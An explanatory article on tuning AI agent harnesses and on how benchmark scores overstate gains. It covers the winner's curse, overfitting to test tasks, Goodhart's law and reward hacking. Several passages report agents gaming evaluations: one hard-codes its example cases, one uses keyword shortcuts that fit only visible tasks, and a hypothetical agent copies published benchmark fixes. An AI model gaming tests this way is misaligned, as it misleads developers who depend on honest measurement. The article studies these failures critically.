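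Different models also work best with different tools. According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches (lists of lines to add and remove), while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Both companies' models can use either tool, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. In *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models*, Trivedy and Daugherty (2026) adapted LangChain's tools and prompts to follow the model makers' advice and tested the result on difficult customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 33% to 53%. Claude Opus 4.7, for which they mainly changed the prompts, improved from 43% to 53%. They had picked tasks that the best models still often failed, which left plenty of room to improve.

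Harness changes do not always matter this much. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) ran 12 models with five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, and the harnesses' pass rates all fell between 42.9% and 45.2%. The choice of model made more difference. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the scores of nine harnesses for one model spanned almost 22 points. A developer can't assume that a gain from a new harness on command-line tasks will carry over to other tasks.

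Changing the harness doesn't fix some failures. Hollon and Tangedipalli raised Nemotron's typical score on LangChain's own evaluation from about 0.80 to 0.84, but its results in long conversations stayed about the same whatever they tried. They concluded that the cause was in the model's weights and that only more training would fix it. Training follows a similar but slower loop. A talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026) described an outer loop, in which developers use feedback and live comparisons to learn what users value, and an inner loop, in which they train the model on tasks that reward it.

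### LangChain's gain of 13.7 points

LangChain's best-known result is from February 2026, when its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the 89 tasks (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*). The team used GPT-5.2 Codex throughout and changed only the harness. In each round, several agents read the transcripts in parallel, another agent combined their findings, and the team changed the harness to address the errors found.

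The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain made five main changes:

- The prompt told the agent to plan, build, run tests and fix what failed, and to compare the results with the task rather than with its own code.
- When the agent tried to finish, control code stopped it and reminded it to check its work against the task.
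- At the start, the harness gave the agent a map of the surrounding directories and a list of available tools.
- Warnings told it when time was running short, so that it would move on to checking.
- The harness counted edits to each file and, after a certain number, suggested a different approach. In some transcripts the agent had tried more than ten small variations of an idea that didn't work.

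The reminder to check works partly because it arrives when the agent would otherwise stop. Running a test can also reveal an error that rereading misses, since the agent may repeat the same wrong assumption.

Trivedy also compared reasoning budgets, meaning how much the model thinks before it acts. GPT-5.2 Codex has four settings: low, medium, high and "xhigh". The agent scored 63.6% at high throughout but only 53.9% at xhigh throughout, because at xhigh it ran out of time on many tasks. LangChain settled on a "reasoning sandwich", with xhigh for planning, high for building and xhigh again for checking, which scored 66.5%.

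The sandwich beat plain "high" by only two or three tasks, and Trivedy saw no large differences between ways of dividing the budget, so the evidence for the sandwich is weak. The poor result at xhigh is more convincing, but it depends on Terminal-Bench's time limits. A developer who can leave the agent running overnight might get better work from xhigh.

The same doubt applies to some of the other changes. Trivedy concedes that real coding usually has no strict time limit. The prompt also told the agent that automatic tests would check its work and that it should follow file paths exactly, which is good advice for passing a benchmark. Running tests before finishing, on the other hand, should help almost any programmer. LangChain did not publish the effect of each change separately, so we can't tell how much of the 13.7-point gain would carry over to ordinary work.

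### Where the tasks come from, and who checks the changes

Two months later, Trivedy described a fuller method in *Better Harness* (2026). It starts with tasks that the team writes by hand, adapts from public benchmarks, or takes from real use. When LangChain's own staff see the agent make a mistake, they post a link to the transcript in the company chat, and the failure can become a task. Cursor similarly gets tasks from real use by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. The request supplies a realistic task, and the code supplies a solution that a developer accepted. Cursor replaces tasks every few months as the way people use agents changes.

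LangChain labels each task with the behaviour it tests, such as choosing the right tool, and divides each category in two. The team uses one part to improve the agent and holds the other back to check that gains carry over to new tasks. It first measures a baseline on both parts. In each round, an agent diagnoses failures from the transcripts and makes one change, which may combine a prompt and a tool if neither works alone. The new version has to pass more tasks without failing any that passed before. Often the total rises but a few previously passing tasks fail. The agent making the changes then gets a list of these tasks and tries to fix them without losing the gain.

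Finally, a person reviews the changes. Trivedy says reviewers often find instructions that fit only the tasks in the optimisation set. These may do no harm on other tasks, but the model still has to read them every time, which uses tokens. In the Nemotron project, Hollon and Tangedipalli rejected one change because it relied on a phrase from a single test, even though it raised the score. They kept a change only if the improvement repeated across trials, and most of the changes they tried failed.

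Trivedy tried the recipe with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models had been asking too many questions, so the loop produced instructions such as "Do not ask for details the user already supplied". If every task had penalized unnecessary questions, the loop could have produced an agent that never asked any. But LangChain also had tasks with vague requests, such as one to monitor a system, where the agent needs to find out what the user wants. For these, the loop added an instruction to ask about the subject of the work before asking about technical details.

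When Anthropic built evaluations for web search in Claude.ai, it learned the risk of testing only questions that need a search. If an evaluation has 50 such questions, such as today's weather, an agent that searches before every reply makes the right choice each time and scores 100%. If the evaluation also has 50 questions that the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, the same agent scores 50%. Anthropic's team wrote both kinds of question and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation before Claude searched about as often as it should.

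### Tasks to climb and tasks to protect

Anthropic uses one set of tasks to improve an agent and another to check that it can still do what it could before. Capability tasks are hard and start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. The regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. When the agent gets good at a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression suite.

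A high baseline makes a decline in performance easier to detect. Suppose an agent normally passes 99% of trials on a regression suite, and after a change it fails four tasks out of 50. The chance of four or more failures without any real decline is well under 1%. But if the agent normally passes 20 of 50 capability tasks, a drop to 16 could easily be luck.

An evaluation is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. If ten of 100 tasks are impossible, the evaluation saturates at 90%. It still works as a regression suite, because the score can fall, but it cannot show improvement. Scores become misleading even before saturation, because only the hardest tasks remain and a large advance in ability may add only a point or two. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's tests used single requests and missed the model's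 progress on longer work.

Scores on Terminal-Bench rose quickly. LangChain's 66.5% put it in the top five in February 2026, but by June the leading agents were scoring about 83% on the slightly revised version 2.1. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were about 4 points apart on version 2.1 when both used Claude Code. In Terminal-Bench's results for the harder version 3.0, the same two models were almost 13 points apart. The evaluation company Vals AI says on its page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that it has stopped testing new models on that version because of saturation, although the best score in its own runs was only 73.2%.

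Running a full benchmark after every edit is expensive, so teams also keep smaller sets. *How We Benchmark Deep Agents* (Hollon and Chase, 2026) describes a "lite" set of mostly hard but solvable tasks that runs about eight times faster than the full set and costs a sixth as much. LangChain also uses its benchmarks to decide what to remove from the agent. It was considering dropping the to-do list and much of the prompt, since newer models may not need them. Such a change can be worth keeping even if the score stays the same, because a shorter prompt costs less to run.

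### When a language model runs the whole loop

A language model can do all of this by itself, including deciding what to test and what to keep. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how well different models do it. One model, the optimiser, edits the harness of another, the target, whose weights stay fixed. The set-up has these parts:

- H is a candidate harness. H0 is the one the optimiser starts from, and H+ is the one it finally submits.
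- The development tasks are for diagnosis. The optimiser can see each task, its result and the transcript.
- The validation tasks are for choosing between candidates. The optimiser sees only a total score.
- The test tasks are for the final result. The optimiser never sees them, and the evaluator runs them only after it has submitted H+.
- The budget limits how much testing the optimiser can do. It can run up to four times as many trials as there are tasks in the development set, and likewise for validation, with a cap on the target's tokens.
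- E(H) is the expected score of harness H on the test tasks, from 0 to 1. Ursekar and colleagues estimate it by running each task three times.

They report the result as a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

g = (E(H+) − E(H0)) / (1 − E(H0))

If a harness starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.70, it has gained 0.30 out of a possible 0.60, so g is 0.5. A harness that starts at 0.80 needs to reach only 0.90 for the same g. If it falls to 0.74 instead, g is −0.3.

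OfficeQA, one of the four benchmarks, has questions about a collection of business documents. It had 49 development, 98 validation and 99 test tasks, so the optimiser could run 196 development trials and 392 validation trials. The target model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its starting harness, a program of about 130 lines with three tools and a generic prompt, scored 0.341.

In the run that Ursekar and colleagues describe, the optimiser was Claude Opus 5, using a simple coding harness called mini-SWE-agent. Its first edit made the target research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. The next edits repaired badly formatted tool calls, discouraged premature answers and added notes on reading the tables in the documents, then made the target more reliable at giving a final answer before it ran out of turns. The last three edits only raised the number of parallel attempts, to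 four, then five, then six. The optimiser submitted the version with the best validation score.

Over three runs, this optimiser's average gain on OfficeQA was 0.67, equivalent to a test score of about 78%. Because of the extra attempts, its final harnesses used an average of 1.8 million tokens per trial, while Claude Sonnet 5's used 0.6 million and scored about 70%. Since g ignores cost, a team that pays for every question might prefer Sonnet 5's harnesses.

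The table gives average gains for all five optimisers with mini-SWE-agent. BrowseComp-Plus tests research in a fixed set of documents, and GAIA has multi-step questions for a general assistant.

| Optimiser | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
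| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Across this harness and a second one that all the models shared, Claude Opus 5 clearly ranked first of the five models and GPT-5.6 Terra clearly ranked last. The order of the other three was uncertain.

These gains look less impressive beside existing harnesses. The best average gain on Terminal-Bench, 0.28, brought the target to about 45%, but the open-source agent OpenCode scored 61% with the same target and no tuning. The best optimiser also scored lower than the best existing harness on GAIA, though it scored about 5 points higher on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

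Ursekar and colleagues also varied the starting harness on two benchmarks, with 45 runs for each start:

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average g | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub that cannot answer | 0% | 0.310 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Research agent with tools | 59.6% | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub that cannot solve tasks | 0% | 0.309 | 30.9 |
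| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode, in a slower build that often timed out | 38.0% | 0.019 | 1.2 |

The gain shrinks even as a share of the remaining room for improvement. On average, GPT-5.6 Terra made the research agent worse. A team with a mature agent should therefore not expect the 10 or 30 points that automated methods can add to a simple one. It might gain one point, which would take thousands of trials to confirm.

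LangChain's recipe relies heavily on reading transcripts, and LangChain sells a product for recording them. In HarnessOpt-Bench, optimisers requested full transcripts in only seven of the 180 main runs, and those that used more of their actions to read evaluation output tended to gain less. This is only a correlation, and Ursekar and colleagues suggest that short summaries of each result may have been enough on these tasks.

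Changing the search tool fixed a failure on one BrowseComp-Plus question. The question asked for the title of a 1980s television episode, and the answer was deep inside a fan's blog. The search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document. The blog came up at least 25 times in each trial, but the target never opened it and guessed instead. Claude Opus 5 changed the tool to also return the passage that best matched the query, and the target then answered correctly in all three trials.

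A harness tuned for one model may improve another's score much less. The OfficeQA harnesses that gained 0.67 with DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and only 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini, two models the optimiser had never used.

Strict hill-climbing, which always builds on the best version so far, can also get stuck when every small change to that version makes it worse. In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep earlier versions and sometimes return to one they have not developed much. With 15 attempts per benchmark, this raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.6% to 69.5%. On three of those benchmarks, the average was 73.9% when they chose which version to build on by score alone, and 79.3% when they also sometimes chose less-developed versions.

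A higher pass rate could mean that the agent solves new kinds of task or that it fails less often on tasks it could already solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguished these cases by running each task many times before and after automated tuning of the agent's harness. On 100 tasks about predicting the charges in legal cases, tuning raised a small model's pass@1 by 25 points. But the number of tasks it solved at least once in 64 trials rose only from 53 to 56. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks that the model had sometimes solved with the old harness and still solved with the new one.

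When the agent could search for information, tuning its harness let it solve some new tasks. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 trials. The tuned harness searched for a name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. But across the hard questions in that benchmark, the two tuned harnesses solved 71% and 73% at least once in 128 trials, compared with 71% before tuning. A larger model with the old harness solved 78%.

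## Why the best score found in a search overstates the gain

A team that tries many changes and keeps the version with the highest score will usually get a lower score when it tests that version again. This happens even if nobody cheats and the graders make no mistakes. Suppose a developer writes 20 variants of a prompt, each of which gives the agent a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and runs each variant once on the whole set. By luck, some variants will pass 55 tasks and others 65. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should score about 69%, an apparent gain of 9 points that is due entirely to luck.

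Choosing the highest score favours variants with lucky errors, so the winning score is too high on average. This is called selection error, or the winner's curse. Trying more variants increases the overstatement. The best of four equally good variants would score about 65% on average, and the best of 100 about 72%.

The example assumes independent runs. If a slow server makes every variant time out on the same tasks, their scores fall together and the best one exceeds the others by less. The example also assumes all the tasks are equally hard. If the agent has a 90% chance on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest, its average is still 60%, but the standard error falls to 3.9 points and the best of 20 variants scores about 67%. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves don't add variation between runs.

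### How much of a gain to believe

Real variants do differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. A simple model treats each score as true quality plus error, measures both as differences from the current version, and assumes that they are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Then the expected quality of a variant with a given score is:

E[quality | score] = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

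The fraction of an apparent gain that we can expect to be real is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is 1/2, so an apparent gain of 10 points has an expected real gain of 5. For the 20 identical prompts, the fraction is zero. Running four times as many independent trials cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the fraction from 1/2 to 4/5 and the expected real gain from 5 points to 8.

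Centring quality on zero means assuming that changes help as often as they hurt, which can be too optimistic. Hu and Tang (2026) tested how often changes help in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and each rewrite was measured on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. If the average change makes an agent 4 points worse, quality is centred on −4, and with equal variances a measured gain of 10 points implies an expected true gain of −4 + 14/2, or 3 points.

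Comparing every candidate with the same current version adds the error in that version's score to every comparison. If that version had an unlucky run, every candidate looks better by comparison. If it was chosen because of a lucky run, a better candidate may fail to replace it.

Hu and Tang's main experiment shows how large selection error can get. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites of its current instructions, and the best one replaced them if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection questions. The model learned from failures on a separate pool of questions, so it could not write answers to the selection questions into its instructions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

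Another test used a newer model and started from an instruction that was already good. On two tasks, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. None of these experiments involved agents or code, but the same statistical model predicts a larger winner's curse where an agent's results vary from run to run. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that 115 of 162 final harnesses had a test score below the best validation score from the search, although a difference between the two sets of tasks could also explain this.

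A public leaderboard has the same problem, because people look at whichever of many entries scored highest. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and comparing the winner's score on each sample with that entry's score on the full set. Two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. This is much less than the 9 points in the example with 20 prompts, partly because the benchmark has five times as many tasks and its entries really differ.

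Even so, 0.9 points is more than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025. The overstatement comes from luck rather than knowledge of the tasks, so keeping the tasks private would not prevent it. Adding tasks would reduce it, but halving it takes about four times as many.

### Changes that fit only the tasks at hand

Overfitting is a different problem, in which changes to the agent encode the particular tasks used to improve it. For example, a developer might add a prompt instruction to look for an empty password because the agent missed one in the login task. The agent will then pass that task reliably, but the instruction will not help it fix a payment form.

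Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes the luck of individual runs, but a version that is overfitted to those tasks, or merely happens to suit them, will keep its high score. The developer needs to test the winner on new tasks to detect either problem.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written request, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The builder could test its work on two example cases. The evaluators then froze the new agent and ran it on six cases the builder had not seen. Of 50 such builds, 11 finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these 11 averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of the 11 had the two example cases hard-coded.

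Overfitting is only part of the explanation. Across all the builds, 58.1% of the traced runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the new agent exited with an error or ran out of time. The unseen cases also tested parts of the request that the examples did not cover. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, checks for this problem by measuring how much a fixed reference design's score drops on the same hidden cases. In one task on multistorey buildings, the scores of the agents' designs dropped further than those of the best-known designs, but about half of the extra drop was related to the size of the hidden buildings.

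AgentSWE's optimisation tasks give cleaner evidence because the builder improved an agent that already worked, and the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to sort tasks into the categories it had seen and gave the agent a prepared plan for each. These changes raised the score by 59.4 points on visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on unseen ones. Some of the gap between the two average gains must be selection error, because the evaluators kept whichever version had scored best on the visible cases.

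### Terminal-Bench with the tasks divided

LangChain measured its 13.7-point gain on the same benchmark whose failures had guided its changes. Several studies of automatic harness improvement, often called harness evolution, have done the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured gains on different tasks from those that had guided the changes.

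One study divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The agent began with a minimal harness that offered only a command line. In each round, it attempted the tasks, a second agent looked for the causes of its failures, and a third edited the harness. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% before and after.

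They also asked whether the computing power would have been better spent on extra attempts. In this comparison, they used all 89 tasks for both improvement and scoring, and gave every method a budget of five rounds or attempts. In one condition, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, the benchmark's tests provided feedback and identified a successful attempt. The scores are averages over the three models:

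| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, each attempt revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |

In both conditions, making five attempts at each task and keeping one scored higher than evolving a shared harness. However, the 82.0% score relied on tests to identify the successful attempt. A developer whose project has good tests can do the same, but someone who wants a market report usually can't. Five attempts also cost five times as much on every future task, while a team pays for a better harness mainly when creating it. If harness evolution had produced a real gain, it could have been cheaper in the long run.

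The results support a weaker conclusion than the severe overfitting that Wang, Zhu and colleagues infer from the flat test result. With tests, the evolved harness gained only 2.1 points even on the tasks used to improve it, so little gain could have disappeared on the final test. The scores were also noisy. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unmodified harness scored 59.4% in one condition and 56.9% in the other, although a single attempt makes no use of the tests. The final test had only 34 tasks and two runs, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of 2 or 3 points, but it does make a general improvement of 10 points or more look unlikely for this method and these models.

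### Gains outside the original tasks

The same study found large gains in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions and either kept the harness fixed or let the agent edit it, including its memory and tools, during play. Editing raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools for exploring and understanding the games, such as `frame_diff`. In five longer strategy and simulation games, editing raised the average by 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

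The agents adapted their harnesses to each game separately, so these results do not conflict with the Terminal-Bench result. A harness that fits only one game is fine if the aim is to win that game. Similarly, a harness that fits only one codebase might be fine for a company whose agent will spend months on it. But it would be a mistake to expect the same gain on a different game or codebase.

*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that gains from a harness search can carry over to other tasks. Its method stores a diagnosis of every earlier attempt and uses the most relevant ones to adjust the harness for each new task. After a search on Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness scored 80.6% on 18 held-out tasks, compared with 72.2% for OpenAI's Codex harness. Huang and colleagues then tested it on six other benchmarks without further search. The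 score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 70.6% to 76.5%, and scores on a multilingual knowledge test and a safety test rose by 3 points each. The other three changed by 0.1 points or less. The harness also improved the Terminal-Bench scores of six other models by almost 10 points on average.

That pattern is hard to explain by overfitting to individual Terminal-Bench tasks. But the samples are small, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 8.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to one and a half tasks out of 18. The two SWE-Bench Pro scores match 12 and 13 successes out of 17, so a single task could account for that gain. Huang and colleagues did avoid one common source of inflation by reporting the Terminal-Bench score of the version they had chosen on validation tasks, 80.6%, rather than the 83.3% reached during the search.

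### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep some tasks out of the improvement process. A team should split each category of task between the held-out set and the set used for improvement, as LangChain does in its later method. Otherwise, most of the database tasks might end up in one set and most of the security tasks in the other, and a difference between the scores could reflect the difference in subject rather than overfitting.

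Some teams also forbid changes that mention task IDs, file names or repairs for individual tasks. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such changes task-specific shortcuts and use held-out tasks to catch them. They divide the tasks into separate groups for improving the harness, finding weaknesses, confirming those weaknesses and running a sealed final test. This leaves fewer tasks for each purpose. Only 49 of the 246 questions in OfficeQA were available for improving the harness.

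A held-out set also becomes less reliable each time developers use its score to decide what to try next, because their choices come to depend a little more on those particular tasks. One defence is to give them less feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that compares a version's score on the open tasks with its score on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the developer learns only that; otherwise, the developer receives the held-out score with random noise added.

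Most of Thresholdout's answers reveal very little about the held-out set, so the number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of that set. It can report overfitting far fewer times. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks are independent samples from the kind of work the developer cares about.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors can't learn from small random differences. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than (log(k)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with √k. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the Ladder's bound by about 1.4 and the ordinary leaderboard's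 worst-case error by 10.

The guarantee is almost useless to a team with few tasks. With 20 submissions and 100 tasks, the expression comes to 0.31, or 31 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. The guarantee is weaker still when several people submit separately, because the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). But these are worst cases. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard when they examined submissions to a real competition on the website Kaggle.

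Strict acceptance rules can also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if it passed a test of statistical significance on the selection questions. With 16 questions, the held-out gain on one task was 7.4 points lower for a small model and 12.3 points lower for a larger one than when they accepted whatever scored best. Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did no better overall than simple acceptance. A larger selection set made the reported score more accurate in every setting, but it improved the final instruction on only some tasks and required 16 times as much testing per candidate.

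It takes fewer evaluations to let the search run on its noisy scores and check the total gain at the end. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the search had never used for selection, which added 128 evaluations to the search's 1,280. This check removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

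Teams that want to know how well their search method works in general need a different measurement. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the final shortlist of candidates and a pool of tasks that the search did not use. They repeatedly split the pool, use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result, then average the scores. The average estimates how well this way of choosing from the shortlist will do on new tasks, rather than how good one winner is.

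New tasks make an overused evaluation informative again, but someone has to write and check them, which took more than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode. The team must also rerun the old version of the agent on the new tasks, because otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score means a worse agent or harder tasks. Equal-budget comparisons also require extra runs. A team that tests a new harness with five attempts per task should give the old one five attempts too. Otherwise, it may credit the new harness with a gain that came from the extra attempts.

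### Flaws shared by both sets of tasks

Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the tasks used for improvement, so they have the same format and the same kind of grader. In OfficeQA's US Treasury documents, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness could include an instruction to look there for units. That instruction would also work on the held-out questions, but it would fail on documents that put units in a footnote.

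Zhu and colleagues look for such benchmark-wide shortcuts by changing how the tasks are presented while keeping the questions and correct answers the same. One AI agent edits the harness, and another searches for a change of presentation that reduces the harness's gain. If the loss also appears on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness must also handle that change. On the 49 OfficeQA questions used for improvement, the first edited harness scored 8.2 points above the original, but 5.1 points below it when Zhu and colleagues changed the format of the search results.

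The researchers also built an artificial benchmark of accounting questions with known shortcuts. A harness produced by a rival method, HarnessEvolve, gained 11.7 points on 208 held-out tasks. The gain was only 3.0 points when the shortcuts were removed, a difference that an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the issues and the order of fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while the gain from their own harness fell from 11.43 to 10.48. This comparison is less convincing because it covers only 21 tasks with five trials each, so the drops amount to five trials for HarnessEvolve and one for their harness. Their selection process had also required their harness to handle this change.

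Testing on held-out tasks leaves the scoring rule unchanged, so it can't reveal a fault in the grader. Suppose the tests for both the search tasks and the held-out tasks don't check for duplicated code, and a new prompt makes the agent finish faster by pasting the same password check into several files. More trials will finish before the time limit, and the pass rate will rise on both sets of tasks.

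## How a score can rise while the work gets no better

Raising a pass rate by duplicating code is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a government may notice that two quantities move together and try to control one by changing the other, but then find that they no longer move together.

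Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's account of audit in British universities. One of its examples is the 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2:1, the less it distinguishes between them.

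### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the slogan.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest score also selects for lucky errors. For example, if 20 prompts are equally good, the one that scores highest does so by luck. The shrinkage formula for the winner's curse estimates how much of a top scorer's lead is real.

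In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose code changes with more tests tend to be better. If a team rewards its agent for every test, the agent may write 400 trivial ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a team changes something that correlates with success but does not cause it. For example, runs with short transcripts may succeed more often because easy tasks take fewer steps. Limiting the number of steps will shorten the transcripts but won't make the hard tasks easier.

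In adversarial Goodhart, someone responds to a measure in a way that serves their own goals rather than the measure's purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. A coding agent does something similar when it looks up the published fix for a bug on a benchmark meant to test whether it can write one. The agent doesn't need human-like motives to do this, because training that rewards passed tests can reinforce the behaviour.

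*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind seems far from what the original law was about. The objection is fair, because luck inflates the winner's score but doesn't usually make the winner worse than the alternatives. The other three mechanisms can make an agent worse at its job.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of the danger. Let J(A) be the average reward that an agent earns by behaving in way A. A proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that:

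J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Switching from A to B then raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

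The safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average proxy reward of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns zero. But the owner gets an average of 0.5 from the first policy and 1 from the second. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective is constant.

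A benchmark that omits anything its users care about will almost always be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Two versions of an agent may be enough to make it hackable, if one passes 67 tasks with duplicated code and the other passes 60 with clean code. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it considers only whether a harmful change exists. A team also needs to know how likely its search is to find one.

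### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a search optimizes a proxy more strongly. They used language models of the GPT-3 generation and reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The proxies were smaller reward models trained to predict the large model's choices.

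In their simplest experiment, a language model wrote n responses and the proxy selected the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection. As n grows, the selected responses become less typical of what the model normally writes. The KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, expresses this change as a number. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true reward follows this curve:

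R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. When d is small, αd is much larger than βd², so the reward rises. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the reward peaks at α²/(4β). The reward then falls, and the gain is gone by d = α/β.

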